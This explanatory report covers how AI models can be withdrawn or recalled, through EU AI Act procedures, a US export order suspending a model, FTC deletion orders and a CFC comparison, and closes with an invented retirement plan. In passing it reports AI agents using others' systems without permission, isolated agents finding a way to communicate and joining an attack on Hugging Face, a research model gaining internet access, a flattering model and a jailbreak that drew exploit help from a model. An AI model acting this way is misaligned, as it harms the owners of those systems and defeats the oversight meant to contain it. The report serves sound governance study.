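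A developer that shuts down a hosted model withdraws and recalls it at the same time. If the weights have been published, taking down the download page is only a withdrawal. A public appeal to delete existing copies might count as a recall even if nobody responded, because a recall is defined by its aim.

Both definitions refer to AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not the models inside them. The Act also lets the Commission have a *model* withdrawn or recalled, but it doesn't define those words for models. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu marks the changes lawmakers made in July 2026 and shows none to either definition.

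For most AI systems, the decision belongs to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of agency that also deals with unsafe toys and machines. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. If the authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
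3. If the company fails to do so, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must inform the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too. The period is 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans.

One country's ban could therefore take nearly four months to spread across the Union, not counting the initial investigation. The procedure also begins with a breach of the Act, and lawmakers have postponed many of the rules a system could break. They did this through Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and, for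 the Article 79 procedure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| National procedure for risky systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcement of existing bans and transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
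| Requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a national authority will therefore find it hard to use this procedure against, say, an unreliable model that screens loan applications. Some countries also have little of the administrative structure needed to use it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

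### The Commission's power over models

The Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, supervises the best-known chatbots. It is responsible for general-purpose models, systems built into very large platforms and search engines, and any system, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a provider that doesn't comply, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. A provider could therefore avoid a recall by promising a stronger filter, which would usually be better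 for its customers.

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had used other people's websites and systems without permission. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, and the Commission does not appear to have requested one.

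The AI Office has started with milder measures. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August to more than 30 providers, mainly ones with which it had no informal contact. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

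The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, so the Commission may be unable to recall a model that causes harm during testing. Ansari cites legal arguments that the Act does cover systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to them in practice.

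The office also has few people to test models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office may have to rely on developers to report their own failures, which they may be slow to do. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

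### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States has no equivalent law, yet in June 2026 it caused the most abrupt withdrawal of a leading model so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either.

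The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it took effect immediately. It did not call for a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading model.

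The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

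A single government can use a law written for another purpose to remove a hosted model worldwide within a day, if the developer is within its jurisdiction. The episode is less informative about removing a model people depend on, because Fable had been on the market for only three days. Few customers can have built products on it, and they could return to the model they used the week before.

The Fable order also shows the danger of a power without agreed conditions for using it. Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written case for the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the administration had reportedly asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily and had met resistance. Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models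 for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The security concern may have been sincere, but a government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked.

### State laws, deletion orders and national bans

Three American states have passed laws on leading AI developers, and none appears to let a state agency order a model taken offline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule.

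Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. Reports and audits could show that a model should be retired, but the developer would still decide whether to retire it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further against smaller companies. In 2021 it found that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to train facial recognition without proper consent. The settlement required the company to delete the pictures and the models built with them, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with the diet company WW over children's data. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain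 Rite Aid to delete its facial recognition models and to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

These orders remove the model itself as well as public access to it, but they depend heavily on the company's word that it has deleted every copy. They punish the unlawful use of data, so they would not cover a dangerous model that was trained lawfully. A court might well consider it excessive to destroy a large general-purpose model worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of what may be a small part of its training data. When the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in September 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the reassurance "We're not telling them to stop".

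National suspensions of chatbots have also mostly relied on privacy law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and reopened it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. As with Fable, the temporary ban led to changes in the product rather than its retirement.

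Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by following more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The study can't show that the programmers who recovered were the ones evading the ban, but it suggests that blocking a model in one country does not fully withdraw it while it remains available in neighboring countries. Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek also could not stop people from using downloaded weights.

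China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, give officials broad powers over services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, retrain the model to prevent it, and report to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked. But suspending a Chinese developer's chatbot in mainland China would not stop companies abroad from using the model's weights.

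### When one developer can act alone

A developer that retires a dangerous model on its own may simply send its users to a rival. How much good it does depends on how many of the people who would misuse the model find another one, and on how useful the other model is to them:

remaining misuse = share who switch × usefulness of the alternative

Suppose that 80% of the people misusing a withdrawn model switch to an alternative (the numbers are invented). If the alternative is 90% as useful for causing harm, 72% of the misuse remains (0.8 × 0.9). If it is only 10% as useful, 8% remains.

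By Anthropic's account, the Fable case was close to the first of these. The company tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that every one could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. The US order didn't apply to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the government may have feared that someone would find a broader way around the safeguards and reach abilities that only Fable had. But taking Fable offline seems to have protected hardly anyone against the technique that Amazon actually reported.

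A developer can do a great deal of good by withdrawing its model alone when that model is clearly ahead of the others, but the benefit lasts only until someone else catches up. It can also act alone when the fault is only in its own model. OpenAI did not need its competitors' agreement to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025. Similarly, Italy could protect its residents' personal data by itself, but a country that bans a model because it helps with cyberattacks can still be attacked from places where the model remains legal.

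A company that holds out and keeps a dangerous model on sale gains customers from the companies that withdraw theirs. Countries had little to gain from continuing to use trivalent vaccine after the polio switch, and most could not get it once production ended. Kim found that few customers change supplier after a retirement, but this is only slightly reassuring because those customers could usually move to a newer model from the same company.

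OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that overall risk would not rise much. A rule like this protects a careful company from losing its market without making anyone safer, but if every company adopts it, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

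This may help explain why some developers now ask for regulation. *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI reversed its position in September 2026 and called for binding national rules. Anthropic wants them to apply equally to all leading developers. Companies cannot easily solve the problem with a private agreement, because competitors that jointly stop selling a product may break competition law.

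OpenAI acted alone twice that September. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests.

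These decisions were a real sacrifice while competitors were releasing new models, so companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. But the decisions stopped training and a release, and did not retire anything customers were using. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Permanently withdrawing a popular product with no replacement to sell would be much harder.

### How countries phased out CFCs

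Governments have already solved a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A country that stopped using them on its own bore the full cost, while the benefit went to everyone and depended on what other countries did.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed first to freeze and then to reduce production and consumption. They originally planned to cut CFCs only by half, but in 1990 and 1992 they tightened the timetable as the science became clearer and substitutes appeared:

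| Main CFCs | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005 |
| Second large cut | None | 85% by 2007 |
| End, with a few exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

Countries that joined also had to stop importing CFCs from those that had not, and later to stop exporting to them. This reduced the profit from staying out and made membership more attractive as more countries joined. Scott Barrett, the economist who analysed the decision to stop polio vaccination, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits were essential to the treaty's success. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries has also spent billions of dollars covering developing countries' extra costs, such as converting factories to other chemicals. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

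The treaty still had to deal with cheating. Reported production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, was close to zero from 2006. Yet *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found from air measurements that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. China increased its inspections, and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

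For AI, the trade limits are the most useful part of the comparison. Countries that agreed to withdraw a model could refuse to buy products or cloud services that contained it, so a holdout would gain fewer customers than it hoped. They would have to identify those products, and tracing a model through several suppliers is much harder than testing a refrigerator for CFCs. A fund could similarly help hospitals and poorer countries pay for replacements.

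The long timetable for phasing out CFCs is less suitable for some AI models. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of CFCs released, so letting developing countries continue for another 14 years did limited harm. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, keeping it available in one country for another year may be enough to cause a disaster. Staged withdrawal makes more sense for a model whose harm builds up gradually, such as one that makes biased loan decisions.

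Detection would also be harder. Air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11 without its makers' help, much as sewage samples revealed type 2 poliovirus. A model running on a private computer leaves no comparable trace in the environment. Ansari rates none of the available controls as adequate against a technically advanced state determined to evade them. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven of them and gave five the same score.

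### Proposals for an agreement

Most proposals for international action would stop developers from building more powerful models and leave existing ones in use. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused in response.

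Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, proposed a much more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in training, track AI chips and ban certain research. People could keep using current applications that are considered safe. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

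The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the closest companies have come to a shared promise about withdrawal. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. They promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. Read broadly, this would require them to retire a model they later found too dangerous. But the promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold.

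A common threshold would help more than another general promise. After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. The first measure matters to whether one company should act alone, since a low score means attackers could get the same help elsewhere. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures at once but does not promise to take the model offline.

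Critics of international limits raise several objections. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong incentive to cheat too, especially if it thinks AI will decide future wars. Inspectors would need access to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. The countries and companies already in the lead could use safety rules to keep others behind. Developers might also improve their methods so much during a halt that progress would jump when it ended.

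Some of these objections are weaker when only one model is being withdrawn. Governments would not have to inspect every training run, and they could check fairly easily whether the main developers and cloud companies had stopped offering the model to the public. They would still find it almost impossible to rule out secret use by a state or private use of published weights. A narrow agreement would therefore work best against a hosted model that criminals want to use, provided the leading developers' governments all took part and no equally capable model was freely available.

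## A worked plan for retiring a risky AI model

Planners can borrow from the polio switch only where withdrawing an AI model works the same way. In the table, an *endpoint* is an address where customers' software sends requests for a model.

| Polio switch | AI model | What carries over | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vials in refrigerators | Endpoints and copies of the weights | One forgotten item can do harm later | The developer can shut hosted endpoints centrally, but copies of the weights never expire |
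| Vaccine manufacturers | Developers and cloud companies | A few suppliers control most of the supply | Anyone with published weights can become a supplier |
| Children's immunity | Defences, such as software patches | Defences limit the harm from whatever remains | Immunity fell after the vaccine went, whereas defences can keep improving |
| Reserve of outbreak vaccine | Preserved weights | The reserve must exist before the withdrawal | Preserved weights help researchers but do not stop copies already in use |
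| Sewage sampling | Monitoring of misuse | Someone has to look for harm as well as for leftovers | Hidden copies leave nothing comparable to sample |
| Spread of vaccine virus | Copying of weights | One holdout can endanger everyone | The virus spreads unaided, but people choose to copy weights |
| Clinics with old vials | People still using the model | Some users will be late | Some people want the model because it is dangerous |

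The last difference matters most. GPEI could recover old vaccine through visits and exchanges because hardly anyone wanted to use it to do harm. Someone who wants a model for an attack will ignore recall letters and may not be on any customer list. A developer should therefore rely mainly on the parts of the supply it controls, and expect to contain the remaining copies rather than recover them.

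*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) also notes that a capable AI agent, unlike a virus, can work out how people mean to halt it and act against them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Closing the endpoint of a model like that may not be enough. The developer also has to cancel the passwords and permissions its agents hold on other systems.

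### An invented case

The case that follows is invented, and so are its figures, except those that come from a named source.

Larch is a large language model. Its developer and three cloud companies sell it to 10,000 customers, including 40 hospitals and emergency services. Six months ago the developer published the weights of Larch Mini, a smaller model derived from Larch. Outside researchers now report that Larch can give a novice serious help in making a dangerous pathogen, despite its filters. Larch Mini gives similar help less reliably.

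### Who decides, and on what evidence

Perez argues that a "kill switch" is useless until someone has settled who may use it, what evidence is enough and whose judgement counts. Larch's developer settled these questions before release. The head of safety, or a deputy, can order a shutdown alone. Two events together trigger the order: two teams working separately reproduce the model's dangerous help, and engineers cannot block it within 48 hours. Contracts require the cloud companies to close access within an hour of the order.

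An hour is strict, but a real order may not allow much more. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said that call came at 1 p.m., while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. A company that still had to work out who could order the shutdown would have lost much of the 90 minutes.

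While the two teams test Larch, the developer can use milder measures than retirement. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for handling AI incidents, describes responses ranging from banning individual users, limiting the number of requests and filtering outputs to removing the model from the market. Larch's developer restricts biology questions to vetted laboratories. If that closes the gap, the developer does not need to retire the model.

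The plan names one person on duty because a power that everyone shares may go unused. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later.

Something similar may happen with AI. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Some of those harms were probably over before anyone could act. But with fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, Perez found that someone was often able to intervene but nobody had clear authority to.

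### Finding the customers and testing a replacement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests in its voluntary playbook on managing AI risks that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, with contact details and incident plans, and make a specific person or team responsible for it. Larch's developer can list its direct customers, but only the cloud companies know theirs. Each seller therefore sends its customers a test message every three months and compares the replies with its traffic. If an account is sending requests but nobody has answered the message, a member of staff phones the customer.

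The developer counts Larch's customers as ready only after their products have run on the replacement, rather than taking their word for it. In Kim's study, 70% of the changes in projects with software designed to work with several models came after the shutdown, compared with 72% in other projects. Most programmers had written the model's name directly into their code.

The replacement has to pass the pathogen tests that Larch failed, or it could pose the same danger. Customers also need to try the replacement on their own work. Only 4.5% of the code changes Kim studied mentioned such tests, so the developer supplies a standard set. Hospitals and emergency services need a fallback that does not depend on the replacement, such as a simpler model or extra staff.

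Some customers will want a back-up that no government or company can switch off. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), an expert said after the Fable order that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. For a Larch customer, the obvious choice would be Larch Mini, which the developer cannot retire, so a badly prepared retirement could increase Larch Mini's use.

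### Closing every seller at once

If one cloud company kept selling Larch for another month, people who were misusing it could move there. So all four sellers have to stop at the same time, much as GPEI asked countries to stop using trivalent vaccine within the same two weeks. A staged shutdown would suit a model that harms only the customers using it, because the developer could learn from the first group to lose access.

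Coordinating several sellers takes preparation. When Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on its own services, access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still being restored, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Such a delay makes customers wait when a model is returning, but during a shutdown it would leave a dangerous model on sale.

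Hospitals that use Larch get their fallback instead of an exemption, because attackers could break into exempted accounts. *Deployment Corrections* describes an imaginary emergency in which a company considers letting trusted customers keep a model and decides against it for this reason.

The developer gives no notice for Larch Mini, since announcing that the download page will close in two months would prompt people who want the weights to download them before then. It asks hosting sites to remove the model and its known copies in the same hour that Larch goes offline. Before the public announcement, it also warns companies that make DNA to order, so that they can watch for suspicious requests. Many copies will survive, and these defences are the main protection against them.

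### How much notice to give

Notice gives customers time to move, but it also leaves a dangerous model running. The developer can put both costs into one sum:

total cost = expected harm per day × days of notice + number of late customers × cost per late customer

Suppose that each customer who has not moved by the shutdown loses $5,000 on average. Without notice, all 10,000 customers are late and lose $50 million in total. Under Kim's formula, 89% are late with 60 days' notice, about 65% with 180 days and about 41% with a year.

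Suppose also that the disaster to be avoided would cost $10 billion. If Larch's availability creates a one-in-a-million chance of that disaster each day, the expected harm is $10,000 a day. The table gives total costs in millions of dollars at three levels of danger.

| Notice | 1 in 1,000,000 a day ($10,000) | 1 in 125,000 a day ($80,000) | 1 in 10,000 a day ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | **50.0** |
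| 60 days | 45.1 | 49.3 | 104.5 |
| 180 days | 34.3 | **46.9** | 212.5 |
| 365 days | **24.2** | 49.7 | 385.5 |

At the lowest level of danger, a year's notice is cheapest. Once expected harm passes about $65,000 a day, 180 days is the cheapest of the four choices, and above about $97,000 a day the developer should shut Larch down immediately. Sixty days is never cheapest, because few customers would move in response and the model would still run for two months. That result holds whatever a late customer loses on average, but it depends on Kim's uncertain figures for the share of customers who would be late.

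Nobody can measure the daily chance of such a disaster precisely, but the developer mainly needs to know whether it is above or below about 1 in 100,000. When experts disagree, it isn't safe to rely on the low estimate, because the higher one can account for most of the expected harm. If 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 seem equally likely, the expected harm is the average of the harm under each estimate, or $505,000 a day, which is far above the level for an immediate shutdown.

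The sum should include only the harm that a shutdown would prevent. If Larch causes $200,000 of expected harm a day, but 72% of it would continue through Larch Mini and rival models, retiring Larch prevents only $56,000 a day. A year's notice is then again the cheapest choice.

An average of $5,000 also doesn't reflect the risk at the 40 hospitals, where a failure could kill patients. Their fallback should be prepared in advance, because keeping Larch available to all 10,000 customers just to protect the hospitals would be expensive.

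Larch's developer settles on 1 in 10,000 a day, after allowing for what would continue elsewhere, and gives no notice.

### Trial outages and the cut-off

An immediate shutdown leaves no time to rehearse, so the developer has been rehearsing since release by switching Larch off twice a year, at first for ten minutes and later for an hour. During each outage, requests fail with a message that names the replacement. In a slower retirement, the developer would hold these outages during the notice period and make them longer each time, so that a customer who had missed the emails would learn about the retirement from a ten-minute outage.

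Some products fail without showing a clear error, as the software did in about 8% of the genuine moves that Kim's checkers examined. After each trial, the developer therefore asks its most important customers what their own users saw. Hospitals join a trial only after testing their fallback themselves.

On retirement day, one order closes Larch's endpoints at all four sellers, including those that run on computing capacity reserved for particular customers and those that serve versions customers have trained further. The order also cancels the permissions of agents that run on Larch. The sellers redirect ordinary requests to the replacement.

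Engineers save the weights, request logs, filter settings and hidden instructions before they erase anything. NIST's *Manage* advises organisations to preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. *Statement 41*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies both to keep compliance records and to wipe or repurpose the computers that ran the system. Wiping the computers first could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

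### Checking customers at random

The sellers can test every hosted endpoint, so they don't need to sample. Larch Mini is harder to check because customers may have built it into their own products. The developer's contracts require customers to remove it and allow inspections.

If 1% of customers still run the model, the chance that an inspector picks one who does not is 0.99. The chance that *n* randomly chosen customers are all clean is about 0.99 to the power *n*. To be 95% sure of finding at least one violation, the developer needs

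1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so it has to check 299 customers. With a list of only 10,000 the exact number is slightly lower, about 294, because inspectors don't visit anyone twice. If the inspection recognises the model only 80% of the time, the number rises to 373.

A clean sample would mean that violations are probably below 1%, but nearly 100 of the 10,000 customers could still be in violation. If there were only ten violators, inspectors would have to check about 2,600 customers to be equally sure of catching at least one. If there were only one, they would have to check 9,500.

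Larch's developer inspects 299 customers at random and then the ones it considers most likely to have kept the model, whereas GPEI's monitors went to clinics chosen by risk.

Sampling customers will not reveal a criminal who has a private copy. Cloud companies could look for Larch Mini on the computers they rent out, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training does. The developer can also track downloads on hosting sites and ask DNA companies about suspicious orders. Finding nothing through these checks is only weak evidence that nobody is misusing the model.

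### The reserve and the review dates

The developer keeps Larch's weights so that researchers can study the fault, but stores them encrypted and offline, and two people must approve any use. Larch returns to the market only if an outside reviewer confirms that the developer has fixed the fault.

Customers need a different reserve, which is enough computers to run the replacement for everyone on the first day. GPEI had most of its outbreak vaccine in bulk when health workers needed vials, and a replacement model would be equally unhelpful without computers to run it. Molodecky and Sutter advise GPEI to decide how large an outbreak response must be before setting its funding. Larch's developer likewise budgets for its full traffic rather than for whatever capacity is free.

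It reviews the retirement after a day, a week and a month, then every three months for two years. Before release, it wrote down what would count as failure at each step and what it would do in response:

| Step | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No decision within 48 hours of the second team's result | The deputy orders the shutdown |
| List of users | More than 2% of requests come from accounts with no confirmed contact | Staff phone them and schedule another trial outage |
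| Replacement | It gives the same dangerous help | Customers move to a simpler model |
| Timing | One seller cannot close with the others | The developer cuts that seller off first |
| Notice | New evidence pushes expected harm above the level for an immediate shutdown | The developer cancels the remaining notice |
| Trial outages | A hospital's fallback fails, or fewer than 80% of requests succeed on the replacement | The developer helps those customers and repeats the trial within a month |
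| Cut-off | Any endpoint still answers after an hour | The seller disconnects the computers running it |
| Customer checks | Inspectors find one violation | They check every customer |
| Reserve | The replacement cannot handle the traffic | Hospitals and emergency services get priority |
| Outcome | Testers can still get the dangerous help easily | The developer brings in governments and shifts money to defences |

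The outcome row measures how easily people can get the help, because waiting for a disaster would show almost nothing about whether the retirement worked. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a day, two years would pass without one about 93% of the time even if the developer did nothing. The developer therefore hires testers every three months to look for the same help using only publicly available models and tools. If they find it within a day, the retirement has failed to remove the danger, even if the shutdown went smoothly.

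### How the plan compares with published guidance

In 2023, *Deployment Corrections* noted that resources on decommissioning AI models were scarce. NIST's playbook now covers many of the steps in the Larch plan, including thresholds for deactivating a system, back-ups and criteria for returning it to use. But it leaves organisations to choose the thresholds and criteria, and NIST is revising the framework the playbook is based on.

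The Australian standard is firmer, since it sets out what government agencies must do. *Statement 40* requires them to define what they are shutting down, analyse the effects and inform everyone affected. The Larch plan falls short of the last requirement, since it includes contacting hospitals but not the patients who use their Larch-based services. However, the standard fits a hospital better than it fits Larch's developer because, according to *Decommission*, it covers a whole working system and treats retiring a model as a separate activity.

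*AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing incident-response methods are not designed for the particular risks of the most advanced AI. It recommends exercises and separate playbooks for developers, the organisations that use their models, and regulators. The Larch plan is a playbook for the developer, so the cloud companies and hospitals still need their own. Government agencies must also prepare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses authorities' readiness for AI incidents using criteria that include emergency plans, agreed coordination between agencies and exercises held since 2024.

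*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviewing incidents without assigning blame, so that the people closest to them will speak honestly. Larch's developer should do the same at its scheduled reviews, because the engineer who forgot an endpoint may be the only person who knows why it was missed.

Companies' published policies offer little guidance on withdrawing a model in an emergency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures. The company had promised to develop emergency procedures, including restricting access to a model, but gave few details. Perez writes that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. That is slightly too harsh on Anthropic, which has promised to write a procedure, but the promise would be of little use in an emergency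 if the procedure had not been written.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. For now, a developer in Larch's position would have to settle those points in its contracts with cloud companies before it had a dangerous model to withdraw.
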